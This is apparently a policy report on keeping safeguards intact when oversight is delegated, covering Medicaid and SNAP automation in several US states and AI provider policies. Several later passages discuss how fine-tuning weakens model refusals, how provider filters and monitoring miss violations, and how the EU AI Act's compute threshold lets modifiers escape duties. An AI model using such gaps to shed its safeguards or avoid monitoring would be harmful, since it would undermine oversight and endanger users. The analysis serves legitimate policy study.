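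The two chains differ most in what a harmed person can do. Medicaid enrollees have rights under federal law, and a small group of them obtained an order that changed how Florida treated hundreds of thousands of others. Parents might be able to sue a toy maker under consumer protection law, but they usually can't sue to enforce its contract with OpenAI.

Sanctions are limited in both chains, but for different reasons. CMS can't replace a state that performs badly, and withholding money may hurt the people CMS is trying to protect. An API provider can cut off a customer within minutes. But unlike a state, which has only one federal government, the customer may then move to another supplier, as the maker of the AI teddy bear appears to have done.

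Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, and the cause is harder to find than it would be in rule-based software. A programmer who breaks one part of an eligibility system while changing another can compare the old and new code to find the cause, but a fine-tuner has no readable code to compare. A better contract or a more honest customer would not prevent this kind of loss unless somebody also tested the model.

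### Food aid in Michigan

Michigan uses an AI system that belongs to both chains. It reviews cases in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people with low incomes buy food. States run SNAP under rules from the Food and Nutrition Service, part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The system runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models, so Google's policies matter too.

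In March 2026 David Knezek, chief operating officer of Michigan's health department, told a state senate subcommittee that the tool checked cases before the state paid benefits. The department later said that the tool flags discrepancies and that staff remain responsible for every decision, according to News From The States' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that the tool, called MiCARA, combines AI with rule-based indicators.

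Knezek said the tool had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) attributes more than $150,000 in potential payment errors to about 1,500 of those reviews, or roughly $100 each. Blake's account suggests that the total came from all 17,500, which would be less than $9 each. Neither figure shows how accurate the tool is, because the state has not disclosed how often it flags correct cases.

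Federal requirements for AI are stricter in SNAP than in Medicaid. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's 2025 memo *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* requires states to get approval before using AI or software that flags cases for extra review. A state must explain how the technology will affect access to benefits, staff duties and privacy. It must also describe how it will monitor accuracy and how it will audit the technology's individual actions when someone appeals.

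| Safeguard | Who asks for it | What Michigan has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Food and Nutrition Service | No public record of an approval appears to exist |
| Human involvement | Food and Nutrition Service and Google | Staff make every eligibility decision |
| Monitoring of accuracy | Food and Nutrition Service | Cases reviewed and potential errors found, but no rate of wrong flags |
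| Audit of individual actions for appeals | Food and Nutrition Service | No public description of the procedure appears to exist |
| Telling applicants about the AI | Neither the memo nor Google's policy | Applicants learn that "data matching and review processes" may verify their information |

In July 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan's *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026) requested the missing records: any application for federal approval, test results, and documents showing whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. The absence of public records doesn't prove that Michigan skipped a step. If Michigan did skip one, the consequences are uncertain, because the memo is guidance and isn't legally binding by itself.

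The memo treats rule-based software more leniently than AI. Texas has a bot that compares state files with death records and automatically triggers a notice of adverse action for people who live alone and appear to have died. A state has to notify the Food and Nutrition Service about that kind of automation but doesn't need its approval, whereas it does need approval for an AI tool that only flags a file for a caseworker. Anthropic's exception for fixed rules has the same weakness.

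### What counts as a human decision

Google bans harmful automated decisions unless a human supervises them. Its earlier wording listed automated decisions about welfare among misleading uses and did not mention human supervision. Google changed the wording in December 2024 and told customers in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the update introduced no new policies. The current version is clearer, but a customer who read the old one literally might have thought it banned such decisions altogether.

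If Michigan's staff really do make every decision, the state probably complies with Google's rule. But the rule covers decisions, not flags, and a flag could lead a caseworker to ask a family for more documents. The family could lose benefits if it didn't send them in time. Staff would have made every decision in that case, but the software would have determined which family had to do the extra paperwork. The federal memo deals with this risk better because it covers flagging directly.

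Federal rules are also more specific about who the human should be. Merit staff, who are public employees hired under civil service rules, normally make the final decision on a SNAP case. However, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) invited states to propose trials in which other workers make those decisions. A state that joined such a trial could have a contractor's employee review the AI's flags. Because the federal agency would have allowed this, it would not count as an implementer weakening the rule, but applicants might still lose some protection.

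Google would have trouble checking any of this. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* explains that Google uses automated classifiers to look for abuse and may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. Oklahoma's contract documents include such an agreement. Michigan's *Cloud Hosting Services* lists a direct contract with Google until December 2027, but does not give its terms or show whether the SNAP tool runs under it. Even full logs would not show whether a caseworker later read the model's answer.

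It isn't clear which developer's policy applies, because Michigan has named Google's platform but apparently not the model. The platform also offers other companies' models, and Anthropic's models remain subject to Anthropic's terms there. If the model were Claude, Anthropic's policy would require the state to tell applicants about the AI, and a general statement about "data matching" would probably not be enough.

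### Why Michigan wants fewer errors

Under the 2025 law, most states with a SNAP payment error rate of at least 6 percent will eventually have to pay 5 to 15 percent of benefit costs, which the federal government has always covered. Michigan's rate was 9.89 percent in fiscal 2025. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* reports that the state could owe about $300 million.

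The SNAP rate is somewhat fairer than Medicaid's new penalty because it counts underpayments as well as overpayments. A state therefore has a reason to correct an award that is too low. But the rate doesn't count eligible families that the state turns away, so the incentive is weakest for families who wrongly receive nothing.

Better case reviews could still help applicants. The Michigan Department of Health and Human Services attributes most errors to problems such as miscalculated income, incomplete documentation, misapplied policy and data entry mistakes. A tool that found these errors could raise some families' benefits and lower others', but Knezek's total does not separate the two. Knezek also told senators that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud", although a payment error is often an honest mistake by the family or the agency.

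Michigan has confused errors with fraud before. Starting in 2013, an automated system called MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in two years. When state auditors later reviewed 22,000 of the cases, they found no fraud in 93 percent. Michele Gilman, a law professor quoted by News From The States, said people could get a human to look at their case only by appealing. The SNAP tool is better in this respect because a caseworker is supposed to check its findings before making a decision. But Michigan has not disclosed how often caseworkers disagree with the tool, so it is unclear how much better it is.

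### The case for delegation

Implementers add safeguards as well as lose them. *Michigan's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), from the state's Department of Technology, Management and Budget, describes a 12-person team that reviews agencies' AI proposals. By May 2025 the team had evaluated more than 50 requests, and the state had added terms about AI to its standard contracts. The document is an award entry and doesn't mention the SNAP tool, so it is evidence of a process rather than of good results. Still, a state team can ask how caseworkers will use a system, which Google can't learn from its traffic.

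Teichmann argues more generally that a model's developer can't put a competent person in every welfare office or hospital, so the organisation that uses the system should be responsible for human oversight. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to train their staff, keep logs for at least six months and stop using a system that poses a risk.

Local knowledge can also improve on a rule that is too blunt. If a developer trained a model to refuse questions about overdoses, a hospital may be right to retrain it to answer them. Georgia's phone agents for SNAP take changes of address in several languages and leave anything that needs judgement to a caseworker. Oregon chose to improve its notices without waiting for a court order.

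These examples are a good reason to treat a federal rule or usage policy as a minimum that implementers can build on, but a weaker reason to let implementers judge their own compliance. Missouri's first home-care algorithm would have cut off far more people than the state intended, and outsiders could discover this because the state had published the algorithm.

Another advantage of delegation is that when 50 states interpret a rule separately, they are unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes, and the states that get it right show the others what is possible. States lose part of this advantage when they buy the same product. Nevada spent about $1 million on a SNAP tool from the software company SAS that gives potential errors a risk score, and West Virginia spent nearly $900,000 on the same technology. Nevada has told reporters that the tool has not caused wrongful denials or delays. West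 Virginia expects its system to be fully working by early 2027, so it still has time to ask Nevada how many of the tool's flags were wrong.

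## What has kept a safeguard intact after it left the body that set it?

CMS cut Nevada's federal Medicaid funding because the state's call centre data were incomplete, using powers that Congress had created for the return of renewals after the pandemic. No other state had received this penalty by April 2024. Nevada had also found that the household renewal fault affected more than 100,000 people, but GAO recorded no funding cut for that fault in any state. CMS got most of its results by other means.

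### Monthly data and the threat of penalties

The Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023 required states to report on their renewals every month from April 2023 to June 2024, and CMS to publish the figures. CMS (2023) explained the penalties in a December 2023 rule. From July 2023, a state that failed to report for a quarter lost 0.25 percentage points of its federal funding rate, and the cut grew by 0.25 points with each further quarter of failure, up to one point. A state that spent $1 billion a quarter and never reported would have lost $2.5 million in the first quarter and $25 million over the year.

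The law required CMS to make the cut once it found that a state had not reported. CMS had more discretion when a state broke the renewal rules themselves. It could demand a corrective action plan, and if the state did not submit the plan or carry it out, CMS could suspend procedural disenrollments there and fine the state up to $100,000 a day. The penalty was therefore automatic for a missing report but not for wrongly ending a child's coverage. This has some logic, since CMS can't correct faults it can't see.

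CMS officials described their work with states as largely a partnership and generally did not require formal corrective action plans, but they required 15 of the states with the household fault to pause procedural disenrollments. By January 2024, five months after CMS ordered states to check their systems, states had reinstated all of the roughly 420,000 people known to have lost coverage through that fault. Tennessee, by comparison, took about four years to load its disability markers properly.

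This is good evidence that a federal agency can get people's coverage back quickly once it knows about a fault, but weaker evidence that any one method works. States faced the new penalties, the possible loss of extra pandemic funding and close attention from CMS at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Restoring coverage is also easier than rewriting software, and some states had not yet finished their software changes.

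The data helped CMS find some problems, such as Ohio's late hearings. CMS learned of others only when outsiders complained. In Arkansas, for instance, concerns from advocates and others led CMS to discover that the state was not checking every route to eligibility for people who had lost Supplemental Security Income. That resembles the failure in Tennessee, but Arkansas changed its process without a trial.

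The special penalties covered only what states did up to June 2024. CMS kept its older enforcement powers and told states to continue reporting renewal data. GAO was concerned that CMS might lose what it had learned, because it had not written down its new oversight practices or planned when to adopt them. In July 2024, GAO recommended that CMS do both. The recommendation page for GAO's *Medicaid* (2024) now lists the recommendation as implemented. As of January 2026, GAO credited CMS with new guidance, continued use of the renewal data and two audit programmes. These changed how CMS works, but GAO did not report that CMS was finding faults any sooner.

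The work requirement will test these practices. In June 2026, MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, recommended that CMS develop a transparent plan for monitoring the requirement. In a comment letter the following month, *Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), MACPAC welcomed the new state reporting that CMS had added to its rule.

### Testing a system before paying for it

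The money CMS pays for software is a larger and more permanent source of influence. According to MACPAC's *State Medicaid Enterprise Systems* (2026), the federal government can pay 90 percent of the cost of building a Medicaid system and 75 percent of the cost of running it, compared with 50 percent of most administrative costs. A state gets the 75 percent only if CMS certifies the system. For a system that costs $40 million a year to run, the state pays $10 million with certification and $20 million without it.

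| Stage | What CMS examines |
|---|---|
| Planning | The budget, the alternatives and the results the state expects |
| Buying | Requests for bids and contracts expected to cost $5 million or more |
| Before launch | Test results and a demonstration of the software |
| At least six months after launch | Data from live use, before CMS certifies the system |
| Afterwards | Monthly reports, with a possible corrective plan or funding cut if the system stops complying |

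A CMS officer, who typically handles one to three states, follows each project. The review before launch comes early enough to prevent harm, and the later review uses results from real cases, which a demonstration can't provide.

The main weakness is that the state supplies the evidence. Under CMS's *Streamlined Modular Certification Guidance* (2025), the state writes the master test plan, presents the software and uploads "only the minimum evidence necessary to demonstrate compliance". CMS staff can ask questions and request more evidence, but they could easily miss a misread rule like the one in Illinois, because the state's test plan would contain the same mistake.

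The measures can miss errors too. MACPAC mentions a federal requirement that systems decide eligibility within 90 days, which a system would meet even if it wrongly rejected someone overnight. States can add their own goals, and the guidance suggests increasing the number of decisions made without staff involvement. That would help enrollees if the automatic decisions were approvals, but a state could also meet the goal with automatic decisions that are wrong.

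Certification also mainly concerns new systems and modules. Under the guidance, states do not need it for enhancement contracts or for reconfiguring existing modules, although they must still set measures and report on them. Most states are adding the work requirement to systems they already have, so some of the biggest changes in years may go live without a new certification review.

CMS reports that well-tested systems, especially those that actual users have tested throughout development, tend to launch successfully. It gives no figures, and a system that launches successfully can still make wrong decisions. The household fault is also inconclusive evidence, because CMS has changed its review process several times and many of the faulty systems predate the current one.

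CMS could remove much of the weakness by writing some of the test cases itself. It has already published the example of Maria and her son John, with the right answer for each. If every state had to run the same few hundred invented families through its software after each major change, a misreading in one state would show up as a different result. Outside testing would have a precedent in these projects, because the guidance already provides for an independent assessor of security and privacy.

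### What better contracts might do

Contractors received 82 percent of the $9.0 billion that the federal government and states spent on Medicaid systems in the 2025 fiscal year, including systems for claims processing and eligibility. CMS, however, deals with the state, not the company that writes the code. Several recent proposals would use the state's contract with the company to make errors easier to see and more expensive to leave uncorrected. None of the senators' proposals is in force.

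Senators Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren and Raphael Warnock published theirs on 20 October 2026, a year after they began questioning the contractors. EconoTimes' *Senate Democrats Seek Medicaid IT Penalties Ahead of 2027 Work Rule* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Contractors would report system errors every quarter.
- The public could read the contracts and the companies' performance records.
- Independent auditors would check the systems.
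- Companies would pay a penalty when a system failure wrongly ended someone's coverage.
- They would repair such failures at no extra cost to the state.

The inquiry showed how little outsiders can find out. The senators asked five companies for their contracts and for how many people their systems had referred as possibly ineligible, and none supplied either. Deloitte said its pay does not depend on disenrollments and that government officials decide who is eligible. Conduent said it generally earns less when enrollment falls. Both statements may be true, but nobody can check them without the contracts. Maximus, another of the five, said it does not build or run the core systems in question.

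Free repairs would remove one obstacle to fixes like those Tennessee put off, but a state official would still decide which fixes to make first. Deloitte should pay a penalty if its programmers get a clear instruction wrong, but it would be unfair to fine a contractor for building exactly what a state like Illinois had mistakenly asked for. A contract would have to distinguish these cases, which requires a record of who specified each rule and who approved it.

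Penalties could also discourage a company from reporting its own errors, which is why the independent audits matter. If a state could afford only one, the audits would probably do more good than the quarterly reports. Contractors would also raise their prices to cover the risk of fines. A large company could absorb that risk more easily than a small one, and MACPAC points out that states often limit competition already by requiring previous Medicaid experience.

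Mello and Nagireddy's proposals would address that part of the problem. As Stanford Health Policy describes them, federal officials would let smaller companies train and test models on Medicaid data in a controlled setting, and would run a website comparing products by function, performance and price. Nearly 50 companies have told CMS they want to build tools for the work requirement, so states may be able to choose from more vendors than they now have under contract.

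States would also evaluate vendors together and require monthly dashboards showing error rates, appeals and procedural disenrollments. A dashboard would have been useful in Tennessee, where the state settled appeals without looking for their common causes. It would have to define errors carefully. If a contractor counted only the mistakes that someone had successfully appealed, bad notices would lower its reported error rate, because fewer people would appeal successfully.

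The call for states to set the cutoff scores of predictive models has a rough precedent in Nebraska's home-care algorithm. The Florida injunction, which made the state pay for its delay, is still the clearest case of outside pressure changing a contractor-maintained system.

### Filters and monitoring on the provider's servers

An API provider, unlike CMS, can keep part of the safeguard for itself. One program, usually a classifier trained to recognise certain kinds of content, can screen each request before it reaches the model, and another can screen the answer before it reaches the customer. The provider can then block the exchange, record it or pass it to a reviewer. A deployer's instructions cannot switch these programs off, and fine-tuning the model does not alter them, since they are separate from it.

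Providers already use such checks, with mixed results. OpenAI's checks may explain why GPT-4o-mini became no less safe when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it, but its monitoring did not catch the AI teddy bear or the many custom GPTs that broke its rules in tests. A provider that keeps control of the servers can enforce its rules, but it still has to detect violations.

Detection is hard partly because violations are rare. Suppose a provider handles a million requests, and 100 of them break its policy. Its filter catches 95 percent of the violations and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the harmless requests (these figures are invented). The filter will flag 95 real violations and about 1,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in ten is correct. If the provider suspended every flagged account, most suspensions would be mistakes, like Belo's. Human reviewers would prevent many of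 these mistakes, but they cost money and would have to read customers' data.

A provider cannot detect some violations from the text alone, because a request may not show that the user is a child or that no caseworker will read the answer. If the provider asked customers about this at sign-up, it could apply a stricter filter to children's toys, as long as the toy maker answered honestly.

Privacy terms, such as Google's logging exemption for some cloud customers, limit monitoring further. A hospital or welfare agency has good reason to want an exemption because its requests may contain medical records or income details. Mistakes by such customers can also do the most harm. A provider could still run a filter that blocks requests without storing them, but it would have no record to examine if someone complained later.

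None of this applies to a model that people have downloaded. The publisher can supply a filter with the model, but whoever runs the copy can leave it out. Patches that restore refusals after fine-tuning also depend on the new owner choosing to use them.

### Making the modifier responsible

Where the developer has no control over a copy, a legislator can place the duty on whoever changed it. The EU's AI Act does this, but only for very large changes. Under the Act, a model's developer is its provider, and providers of general-purpose models have duties such as documenting how they trained and tested them. In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the modification has to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic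 risk. The Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modifier used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

A common rule of thumb shows how high that line is. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. For example, a developer might train a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. If a company then fine-tunes it with three passes over 1,600 examples of 500 tokens each, the model processes another 2.4 million tokens.

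| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One third of the original | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| The company's fine-tuning | 2.4 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The company is about two million times below the threshold. Even with a billion tokens of training data, far more than most companies would use, it would still be 5,000 times below. Yet 1,600 examples were enough to weaken refusals in many of the versions Cao and colleagues tested.

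The Commission's test is reasonable for capabilities, since making a model much more capable usually takes a lot of computing power. It is a poor test for safeguards because a modifier can weaken them with very little of it. The guidelines treat computing power as an indication, not the only possible trigger, so a smaller change could in principle count. But a company that fine-tunes a model on customer emails would have little reason to think it had become a provider.

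Responsibility is less clear below the line. According to Orrick, neither the Act nor the guidelines assign it directly, but they imply that the original provider remains responsible, except perhaps when the modifier sells the model under its own name or trademark. A developer could therefore be responsible for a change it doesn't know about, because the Act does not require modifiers to report back. Orrick advises developers to use contracts that require customers to report modifications, let developers audit them, and limit what customers may change.

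Such contracts suit a developer that licenses its model to a few known companies, but they are poorly suited to open models. A developer that restricts modification may lose the exemptions the Act gives to free and open-source models, although the guidelines allow narrow, safety-related limits on use. The licence audits also found that such terms often disappear when people build on a model.

A lower threshold would catch more of the harmful changes, but it would also impose a developer's paperwork on thousands of small companies and hobbyists. A lighter duty would make more sense, such as requiring anyone who fine-tunes a model and offers it to the public to repeat a standard set of refusal tests and publish the result. A few hundred test requests cost little to run, and they measure the refusal behavior that fine-tuning damages.

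The law is also too new to have much of a record. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission can enforce them only from August 2026, and models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The duties for high-risk uses, including human oversight by a welfare office that deploys AI, were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for such uses. Even on the original timetable they would have been in force for only four months by December 2026, so they cannot yet show whether legal duties on deployers keep safeguards in place.

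### What stronger control costs

Every extra check takes time. CMS has 60 days each to review a state's plan for a new system, its request for bids and the contract. If CMS used all of that time, the reviews would take 180 days, about a third of the 18 months between the passage of the work requirement and its start date. A request for more information about the plan restarts its 60 days. The state also needs roughly six months to prepare for the review before launch, though it can do other work meanwhile. Delay is worth accepting for an untested system that could remove people from Medicaid, but it is harder to justify for a repair, because people keep losing coverage while officials review the fix.

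Stronger control also gives the higher-level body power it can misuse. The Trump administration has withheld Medicaid money, or threatened to, in what it calls a nationwide campaign against fraud. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *State Medicaid directors defend program integrity as Dems cry foul*, reported that Democrats at a House hearing in June accused it of targeting only states their party leads. Whatever the merits of those cases, a state that fears political punishment may be less willing to admit a fault in its software. Fixed formulas, such as the automatic cut for missing data, leave less room for favouritism than open-ended discretion, though they can also be crude, as Nevada's penalty suggests.

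AI providers have a similar power over small customers, who may lose access to a service they depend on if a classifier makes a mistake. A badly set filter can also block useful answers in every product built on the model, including products whose users could have handled them safely.

When renewals resumed, CMS left room for local adaptation by letting states depart temporarily from certain rules on request. Four of the six states that GAO interviewed had permission to renew some people with little or no income using figures from their last renewal if current databases had no income data for them. Before allowing this, CMS used past records to estimate how many ineligible people would stay enrolled as a result. States could also accept new addresses from health plans without confirming them with the enrollee. CMS concluded that this change saved work and did no harm, and added it to its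 permanent rules in April 2024.
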